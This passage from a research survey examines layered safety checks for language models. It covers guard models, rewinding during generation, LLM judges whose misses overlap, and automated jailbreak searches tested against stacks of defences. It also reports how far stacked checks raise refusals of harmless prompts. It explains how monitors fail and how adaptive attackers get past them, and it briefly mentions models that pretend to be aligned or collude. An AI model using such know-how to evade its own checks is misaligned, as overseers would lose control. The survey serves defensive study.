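| With reasoning | 43.8% | 59.0% | 58.1 | – |
| With reasoning, with CARE | 72.0% | 88.9% | 67.8 | 101.0 |

The large improvement under both judges is better evidence than the original result because neither judge is part of CARE. The WildGuard figures are more independent, since an earlier version of the Qwen3-235B judge helped label the training data for CARE's guard model. The judges' estimates of the remaining harm differ. Without reasoning, 14.3% of CARE's responses were unsafe according to Qwen3-235B and 4.3% according to WildGuard.

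Quality rose in this test, although introspection had lowered it slightly in the original tests. One possible reason is that unsafe answers were far more common in this test, and a judge may rate a safe answer to a harmful request as better.

Four of CARE's five authors also worked on Qwen3Guard, so this was not an independent replication. No outside team appears to have repeated the tests of CARE or AURA. Zhao and colleagues did not remove components one at a time, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the critique.

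CARE can only retract text that is still in the buffer, so a late alarm is of little use. People marked the sentence where each of 813 responses became unsafe, and the guard model first raised an alarm in that sentence 86% of the time. For responses that included the model's reasoning, the guard model detected the harm within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases. In the other cases, a 40-token buffer would have released much of the harmful text before the alarm, which may be one reason CARE did worse with reasoning.

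An alarm can also come too early. *FreoStream* (2026) explains that guard models of this kind can't see the tokens still to come, so they tend to block sensitive but harmless text and miss harm in adversarial conversations. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared alarms with human labels on 300 responses and found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard tended to react before the unsafe content appeared. This partly helps CARE, because nothing harmful has left the buffer yet.

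How much rewinding disrupts harmless requests depends on how often the guard model flags responses that would have stayed harmless. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the same 8-billion-parameter version flagged only 0.76% of responses on XSTest and 0.13% on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that look dangerous. It flagged 10.46% and 4.50% of the prompts themselves. A developer who used this guard model only to trigger rewinds would therefore disrupt far fewer harmless requests than one who also let it block prompts.

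### Rewinding without a separate guard model

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* places CARE among several methods that check the text periodically during decoding and rewind if a check fails. One way to reduce the overhead is to have the generating model do the checking. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) pause the model every 32 tokens and give it a sentence to complete about whether its text is harmless or harmful. If "harmful" is the more likely word, the system returns to the last checkpoint that passed. This combines rewinding with a yes-or-no self-check, since the model writes no explanation.

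On one set of harmful requests, a single check reduced Llama 3.1-8B's rate of unsafe responses from 77.5% to 11.1%, and checking until the end of the response reduced it to 5.9%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. A model can only rewind from harm that it recognises, however often it checks, and checking worked less well on adversarial prompts that use language games. One check lowered the rate only from 88.6% to 85.2%, and continuous checking left it at 46.2%. Qwen2.5-7B improved even less on those prompts, from 95.8% to 84.8%.

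Phan and colleagues tested six separate guard models with Qwen2.5-14B. The strongest, NemoGuard, left a smaller share of responses unsafe than continuous self-checking did on three of six test sets, a larger share on two, and the same share on one. On one set, NemoGuard left 3% of responses unsafe and self-checking left 9%, while on another, NemoGuard left 6.4% and self-checking left 1.0%.

### Component tests from 2026

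Two papers from 2026 combine similar checks while training a model. Sel and colleagues trained models to rewind, using a language model as critic, and also tested the critic. It was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-built examples, but all 100 contained a violation, so the test did not measure how often the critic flags harmless text.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agent proposes repairs to its own failed attempts, and a verifier scores them again before they become training data. This resembles AURA's pairing of critique with a reward model. When the researchers removed the second scoring, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B rose from 54.0% to 62.1% on AgentDojo, a test with planted malicious instructions. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, the harm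 rate rose from 12.5% to 28.1%.

Every version used the same number of repairs, verifier calls and training steps, so extra computation can't explain the difference, though it might in AURA. The result supports scoring a model's corrections before relying on them, but more than half of the AgentDojo attacks still succeeded even against the complete method.

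## Whether the checks' errors are independent

The joint miss rate of two checks is the share of harmful cases that both let through. It depends on how often each check misses and how much their misses overlap.

### The joint miss rate

Let E₁ equal 1 when the first check misses a harmful case and 0 when it catches it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second check. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both checks miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance is therefore

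Cov(E₁, E₂) = P(both miss) − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of unsafe outputs and their misses are independent, both will miss the same output 1% of the time. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.43, the extra overlap is 0.43 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 3.9 percentage points. Together the checks then miss 4.9%, almost five times the rate for independent checks.

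The second check still cuts the share of harmful cases that get through from 10% to 4.9%. An independent check that missed 49% of harmful cases by itself would do as well, and one that missed 30% would leave only 3%. A developer may therefore gain more from a weaker but independent second check than from a second copy of a good one.

Correlation can reduce false refusals of harmless requests. Suppose the two checks each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests, again with ρ = 0.43. A veto stack then refuses 3.1% of them instead of 4%, because many of the false alarms fall on the same requests. In a cascade, correlation instead lowers the miss rate from 19% to 15.1% but raises false refusals from 0.04% to 0.9%, because the second check repeats many of the first one's mistakes.

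### Why the correlation has a ceiling

Two checks cannot jointly miss more cases than the better one misses alone. If the miss rates are 5% and 10%, the joint rate is at most 5%, so ρ cannot reach 1. For p₁ ≤ p₂ the maximum is

ρ_max = √[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))]

which is 0.69 in this case. For miss rates of 1% and 50%, it is only 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 looks negligible, but for those two checks it would mean that the weaker one misses every case the stronger one misses and adds nothing. A reported correlation is hard to interpret without the two miss rates.

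### Rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether the error rates of checks on software agents multiply, as they would if the errors were independent. These checks decide whether an action the agent proposes, such as a shell command, should run. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a text pattern in the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

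Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.43 in the example above. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairs that combined a judge with rules. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other.

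To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. Two checks that each miss 10% count as 2 layers if they jointly miss 1%, 1 layer if they jointly miss 10%, and 1.3 layers if they jointly miss 4.9%.

When the checks' miss rates differ, n is above 1 even if their misses overlap completely. For example, if one check misses 10%, the other misses 50%, and the second misses everything the first does, n is 1.54. Yang therefore reports the value for complete overlap beside each result. The table uses Yang's strict definition, which counts referring an action to a human as a miss.

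| Stack | Equivalent layers | Value if misses overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |

Four judges gave less protection than four independent checks would, and they scored worse on this measure than the rules combined with any one judge. But the measure removes the effect of accuracy, so a stack that scores better may still let through more harm.

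The evidence for the rules' independence is also weaker than a figure close to 2 suggests. The joint miss rate of 1.3% comes from seven actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rule pairs did not pass Yang's formal test of whether the errors were close enough to independent. The study found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not rule one out.

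### What another check adds

Developers would normally choose a new check by its accuracy. Yang tested whether accuracy predicts a check's value to a stack by taking each of the four possible sets of three judges and counting the dangerous actions that all three missed. The four sets had 98 such misses in total, with some actions counted more than once. The next table shows how many of these misses each added check caught, again under the strict definition.

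| Addition | Miss rate alone | Further catches |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth judge | 13.3% (average) | 22 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with extra cloud-computing patterns | 11.1% | 86 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

On their own, the rules and the average judge were almost equally accurate, but the rules caught about four times as many of the remaining cases. Adding cloud-computing patterns reduced the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but the new patterns caught none of the cases that every judge had missed. The list of 50 patterns missed most of the dangerous actions but caught nine.

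### When a check refers the case to a person

A judge in this study could also return "review", which passes the decision to a human. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was the most accurate judge. Counting "review" as a miss raises its miss rate to 9.8%, which is typical of the judges in the study.

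Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches, and counting them favoured GPT-5.5 each time. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more actions, but eight of those were referrals. Counting referrals also made GPT-5.5's errors look less correlated with the other judges' errors.

The right count depends on whether someone reviews the referrals and how well. If a reviewer wrongly approved one in five referrals, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer together would miss about 3.1%. The study had no human reviewers, so it could not measure how often a reviewer would wrongly approve a referral.

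### How far Yang's results extend

Yang tested the checks on a fixed set of actions, whereas an earlier study of seven checks used an adversary who adapted to them. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then try to deceive the judge. Even if the two checks' errors are nearly independent on a fixed set of cases, that does not protect against an adversary who searches for cases that both miss.

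The rules also did much worse on unfamiliar material. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two sets that their developers had used to tune or patch them, but 52.9% in a third set about cloud services and other areas the rules did not cover. A check that misses half the cases still lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their errors are independent. On a separate collection of risky code from another team, every check missed most cases, and the errors in pairs combining the rules with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

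All these checks apply to actions, which often contain recognisable commands. Harm in prose has fewer fixed patterns, so a list of rules would probably catch less of it. Most checks that developers use on prose (reward models, guard models and self-critique) rely on language models, so the correlated judges are the closer comparison. Yang's figures don't establish how strongly the errors of those checks overlap.

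### Hard cases

Checks can miss the same cases without having anything in common except the cases themselves. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy and two checks each miss 2% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each check misses 42%. Overall, each check misses 10%. If their errors are independent within each group, they jointly miss

0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6%

Mixing the two groups alone produces a correlation of 0.28. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software in 1985. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), the same model covers pairs in which one system produces a flaw and another has to detect it. If b(x) is the chance that the first system produces the flaw in situation x, and t(x) is the chance that the second fails to detect it, the average share of flaws that escape is

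E[b(x)t(x)] = E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

The covariance is positive if the second system misses mistakes in the same situations where the first makes them.

The correlation between the checks' errors can also be negative. If each check in the example were instead weak on a different 20% of cases, and reliable on the cases where the other is weak, each would still miss 10% overall. Together they would miss only 0.4%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Ghanem attributes the general result to Littlewood and Miller, who showed that deliberately using different methods can in principle have this effect. To get it, a developer has to look for checks with different weaknesses, since different names or suppliers do not guarantee them.

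It is unclear how much of the judges' overlap comes from hard cases. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from the number of other checks that missed it. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks were used for the estimate and whether referrals counted as catches. The rest could come from weaknesses the judges share or from difficulty that the estimate did not capture.

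### The N-version programming experiment

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method was in practical use by the 1980s, including in the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which used a pair of programs. Predictions of the method's reliability assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

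In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

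The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Using programmers from two universities did not prevent this, since the common faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. The programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

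Knight and Leveson rejected independence for this one problem. They concluded that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of the method's proponents disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Five AI coding systems, running various models, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs despite coming from different systems and languages. The most common cause was a geometry mistake in which the program computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest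 circle containing them.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. Voting could not correct the shared geometry mistake when two of the three programs had made it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

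Very low joint failure rates are hard to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical software needs. Safety checks face the same problem. If two checks never miss together in 560 harmful cases, the true joint miss rate could still be about 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 harmful cases with no joint misses.

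### Common training and similar models

Language models have more in common than programmers who work separately. Ghanem lists overlapping training data, descent from the same base model, similar safety training, and shared software and prompts. Buying checks from two companies may avoid a shared base model, but much of the training data may still overlap. Ghanem is writing about software security, where a model that has learned an insecure habit from public code may both write the flaw and treat it as normal in review.

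Self-critique has the same structure, and Ghanem proposes a ratio that could measure the problem. It divides a reviewer's miss rate on flaws the generating model produced by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If a model missed 40% of the harm in its own drafts and 20% in comparable drafts from elsewhere, the ratio would be 2. The two sets of drafts have to be equally difficult to review, or the ratio will partly measure difficulty.

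*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On a larger set of models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

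Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Even after accounting for those factors, they found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Replacing a check with a more accurate model may therefore lower its miss rate but make its errors overlap more with those of the other checks.

These percentages are not values of ρ. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline. The survey also covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong.

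### Does a different kind of model help?

Gorbett and colleagues measured both parts of the joint-miss formula for 15 open models judging whether statements were true. An error meant accepting a false statement, much like a safety check accepting a harmful response. They compared each model's written answers with a probe on its internal activations, after adjusting the answers so that the model and its probe accepted the same number of statements.

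Pairs of written answers jointly accepted 13.3% of false statements, while pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1%. Almost all the improvement came from the probes' greater individual accuracy. The joint acceptance rate expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the additional overlap barely changed, from 4.0 to 3.7 percentage points. These results are for pairs of probes, which is a different arrangement from combining a probe with a guard model.

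Choosing models from different families had less effect. It lowered the average correlation between probes of one kind from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, joint errors rose slightly. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing particular pairs would help a developer far more than choosing different families.

The same paper describes a way to find some shared errors without labels. The researchers give two models a pair of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

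### More than two checks

Average correlation also limits the value of a large panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula from survey sampling converts this to an effective number of independent votes:

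k / (1 + (k − 1) × average ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on a second set of sentences the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. This effective number measures votes and differs from Yang's equivalent layers. Weak judges can outvote a good one in a panel, but they cannot cancel its block in a veto stack.

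With three or more checks, even exact correlations between every pair do not determine how often all of them miss together. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of cases and no two are correlated, so each pair misses 1% together. If all three were fully independent, they would all miss 0.1% of cases. But the third check might catch every case that the first two both miss, making the rate zero, or it might catch none of them, leaving the rate at 1% and adding nothing to the first two.

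Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. The count is small and the task is not a safety test, but in general pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the checks fail together. They can help a developer choose candidate checks, but the developer has to run the assembled stack to measure its joint miss rate.

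### Shared failures of whole alignment techniques

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models safe in the first place. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Some techniques are widely used, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a reward model built from human judgements. A variant uses an AI's judgements instead, as Constitutional AI does. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

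They judge that five conditions could make all three of these techniques fail. The first three are that capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, and that safe behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. The fourth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. The fifth is that judging an answer is little easier than producing one. Reward models and self-critique also rely on judging being the easier task when they check text during generation.

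Other combinations overlap less. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations. Dung and Mai think early deception could defeat it, but they expect it to withstand several problems that could defeat debate, including collusion between models and emergent misalignment. In their table, the only definite failure that debate and representation engineering share is that training might not carry over to new situations.

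The table contains judgements of yes, no or unclear, with no probabilities, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might fail at very different levels of it, so a shared weakness does not make their errors perfectly correlated. The concern is greatest for a condition that would defeat every technique in use. If such a condition had a 5% chance of arising, adding more techniques with the same weakness could never reduce the chance of joint failure below 5%. Adding a technique that still worked under that condition could, even if it were less reliable than the others.

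## Whether a full stack beats its best single check

On a fixed set of prompts, a veto stack lets through no more harm than its best single check. But the gain may be too small to justify the extra false refusals, and it may disappear when an attacker adapts to the stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested both possibilities by attacking seven checks one at a time and then together.

### Seven checks, one at a time

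The study mainly used Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model with weak safety training. The researchers chose a weak model because they could only find failures shared between checks if the checks sometimes failed. They repeated the tests on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more often. An automated search tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and adapted its prompts to each check. Each search was run three times, giving 300 attempts per check, and a language model graded the responses for harm.

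| Check | What it does | Attack success on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the response | 3% |
| Perturbation check | Runs four slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a response from the majority | 65% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with text that the model finds very improbable | 72% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies activations halfway through the network | 73% |
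| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual surface patterns | 74% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies activations near the start of the network | 75% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that makes the model readier to refuse | 75% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. The perturbation check had a small but clear effect, and the other five results were within the margin of error of the result with no check. Each search against a check began with the prompts that the search without a check had found, which gave it more time to succeed, so the two rates of 75% are not evidence that a check helped the attacker.

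A check that fails against one attacker can still stop another. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from a well-known fixed attack, but none of the prompts that the search had adapted to the filter.

### Do the checks fail together?

Alotaibi and Ahmed ask separately whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each check using a different prompt for each check, whether two checks miss the same prompt, and how much gets through the full stack when the attacker adapts to all the checks at once.

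A stack of two checks can stop a request that an attacker could get past either one alone. This happens when one prompt gets the request past a guard model and another gets it past a probe, but no single prompt gets it past both.

To answer the question about requests, the researchers recorded which of the 100 got past each check and computed the correlation φ between each pair of records. For the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Separate runs of the same search with no check in place also tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62, so the correlations between checks are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

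Only five of the fifteen pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026. The 0.62 is an average of three comparisons that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so differences this small could easily be chance. The checks' failures were therefore correlated, but no more than the failures in two runs against the bare model.

Much of this correlation came from hard cases, as in the previous section. After the researchers accounted for how often each request succeeded with no check, the average φ for the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Pairs that included the guard model had a φ of 0.11 or less, but the guard failed so rarely that a high correlation was impossible.

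To answer the question about prompts, the researchers ran every check on the same 800 prompts, taken from all the searches. Four of the seven checks left the model's own response unchanged on at least 770 of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 with each other because neither changed any of the 800 responses. A developer could mistake this for a shared blind spot. Running the bare model on the same prompts shows that the two checks were inactive, because each also has a φ of 1 with the bare model.

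### What got through the assembled stack

The search then attacked whole stacks. The last column below shows the share of requests that got past every check in the stack when each was tested separately. A developer could calculate this figure without attacking the stack.

| Stack on Vicuna | Attack success | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven checks | 2% | 3% | 2% |
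| Six checks, without the guard model | 57% | 65% | 47% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 72% | 65% |
| Both probes | 75% | 73% | 67% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation check | 66% | 65% | 59% |

All seven checks together let through 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 for the guard model alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The six weaker checks together did better than the best of them, the perturbation check, did alone. But the 95% intervals overlap (51–62% for the six together and 59–70% for the perturbation check), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

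None of the four pairs beat its stronger member. However, no pair included the guard model, and in three pairs neither check had a measurable effect by itself. The tests show that adding an ineffective check gains nothing, but not what happens when a developer combines two effective ones.

In all five stacks without the guard, more requests got through than the separate tests predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the checks, but randomness in the search can explain much of it. With no check, a run succeeded on 74% of requests, and φ between runs was 0.62, so by the joint-miss formula two runs would both succeed on about 67%. The same method would therefore predict 67% for two checks that did nothing, when the true figure is 74%. This difference of about 7 points is close to the gap for the three pairs of ineffective checks. With six checks, a request counts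 only if it succeeds in six separate runs, which lowers the prediction further. The gap is weak evidence that the checks interfere with each other, but it is a good reason not to estimate a stack's strength from separate tests.

On Llama 2, the search succeeded on 15% of requests with no check and about 1% with the guard model. Against all seven checks, it never succeeded in 300 attempts. The six checks other than the guard model let through 6.3%, slightly more than the refusal prompt alone (5.3%).

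### False refusals of the assembled stack

The same study measured false refusals on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, which resemble its harmful ones. The false refusal counts include refusals by the model itself.

| Arrangement on Vicuna | JailbreakBench harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 8% | 16% |
| Perturbation check | 20% | 31% |
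| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Seven checks, predicted from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| Seven checks, if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Seven checks, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60% prediction counts every prompt that at least one check refused in the separate tests. It is well below the 81% expected if the checks refused independently, because they often refused the same harmless prompts. But the full stack refused 23 prompts that no single check had refused, which cancelled the benefit of that overlap. The refusal prompt and the perturbation check both change how the model generates its response, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

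Adding six checks to the guard model therefore prevented about two more successful attacks in 300 attempts, while false refusals rose from 26 to 83 in 100. Ordinary users would see fewer false refusals because most of their requests look less suspicious than these test prompts. But a low false refusal rate on ordinary requests doesn't guarantee a low rate on sensitive ones. The researchers set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the probe blocked 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts.

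Llama 2 refused half of those prompts with no check in place. With all seven checks, it refused every harmless prompt in both sets.

### A different attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate tests with another attack, in which a language model wrote the prompts. This attack tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the original search, so a lower success rate is unsurprising.

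| Check on Vicuna | Original search | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation check | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Other four checks | 72–75% | 21–24% |

The guard model failed about six times as often against the new attacker, even though this attacker made far fewer attempts, and was barely better than no check. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the original search, was now the most effective check.

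A developer who doesn't know which attacker will appear can't know which single check is best. This uncertainty supports stacking better than the tests of the assembled stack do. A stack containing the guard model and the refusal prompt might resist both attackers, though with many false refusals. The study reports results for the language-model attacker only against separate checks, so it does not show how such a stack would perform.

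The best check can also change with the model it protects. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness. It reduced the share of unsafe requests accepted from 18.1% to 7.5% on a small DeepSeek model, but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on Llama 3.1-8B.

### Disagreement between graders

The finer comparisons in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study depend on how the graders judged harm. The main grader declined to judge 240 of about 8,000 responses, and a second grader found 167 of those harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most checks. The two graders agreed 78% to 87% of the time on samples they both judged.

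One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses, mostly ones that were difficult for the main grader, and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels raised attack success by up to six points for a single check. That is too little to affect the guard model's advantage over the other checks against the original search, but it is as large as many of the differences between the weaker checks.

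The study covers single-message attacks on two small models from 2023. Newer models refuse more reliably, and developers can now use stronger guard models.

### Newer models and an equal limit on false alarms

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested stacks on Gemma 4 31B using 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt wording. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight tries, but only 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in either softer version. Two automated graders both found harm in the answers to 297 of these, so the softer wording had not simply made the requests harmless.

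These 344 requests are a useful test because only another check can stop them. A guard model's benchmark score usually counts every harmful prompt it flags, including those the protected model would refuse anyway. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly found that the middle-layer probe on Llama 2 blocked 514 of 800 adversarial prompts, almost none of which would have succeeded.

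Karne compared four guard models, two probes and Latent Guard, which measures a prompt's activations against averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Each check was allowed to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. For a whole veto stack to stay at 1%, each member has to flag fewer prompts than it would alone. The strongest check was gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that reasons over a written policy. The table shows it alone, with WildGuard, and with all the other checks.

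| Arrangement | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmful requests let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| With WildGuard, as a veto pair | 1% | 163 |
| All seven checks, as a veto stack | 1% | 184 |
| With WildGuard, averaging their rankings | 1% | 133 |
| With WildGuard, each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, less strict limit | 1.8% | 116 |

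At the 1% limit, none of the 21 veto pairs beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The best pair was not measurably worse (95% interval 145 to 180), but stacking all seven checks let through 31 more requests than the best single check. Leaving each check at its own threshold appeared to help mostly because it flagged more prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard could flag the same 1.8%, it let through only eight more requests than the pair.

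Averaging worked better than a veto for this pair. The method ranks a prompt's score on each check against the scores of ordinary prompts and averages the two ranks, so two moderately suspicious results can together cause a flag. This was the only one of the 21 pairs where averaging beat the best single check, and the result depends on a check whose verdicts at the 1% threshold changed on 17% to 25% of requests between runs.

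Improving one check did far more than adding others. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three kinds of wording. On held-out requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the share that got through fell from 78% to 6%, still at the 1% limit. However, the training matched the test unusually closely. On 24 outside test sets, average detection rose from 44% to 55%, while false alarms on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

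### Stacks that beat their best member

Other tests show a clear benefit from stacking. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences and chose five representative attacks from a set of 19. They counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked, and allowed 5 to 80 attempts depending on the type of attack. The table gives relative reductions in attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the relative change in answer quality on three other models.

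| Arrangement | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard on prompts | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| A 20-billion-parameter guard model on prompts | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| All three on prompts | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| Llama Guard on responses | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard on responses | 70.8% | −6.8% |
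| Llama Guard and WildGuard on responses | 83.7% | −7.4% |

WildGuard alone cut attack success to about 20% of its original level, and the stack of three checks cut it to about 6%. The two extra checks removed more than two thirds of what remained after WildGuard, with almost no further loss of quality.

These results are compatible with those of the other two studies. Every guard model in the table was effective by itself, unlike most of the checks around Vicuna in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The attacks were also varied, which helps a stack if different checks stop different attacks. Luo and Han acknowledge that they chose the attacks for their success against unprotected models, not against the stacks. They also let each added check add its own false alarms, whereas Karne held the total constant.

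Luo and Han then tried three of their stacks on newer models.

| Stack | Reduction, GPT-5.4-mini | Reduction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% on both |
| Four checks | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0% and 7.2% |
| Six checks | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6% and 8.0% |

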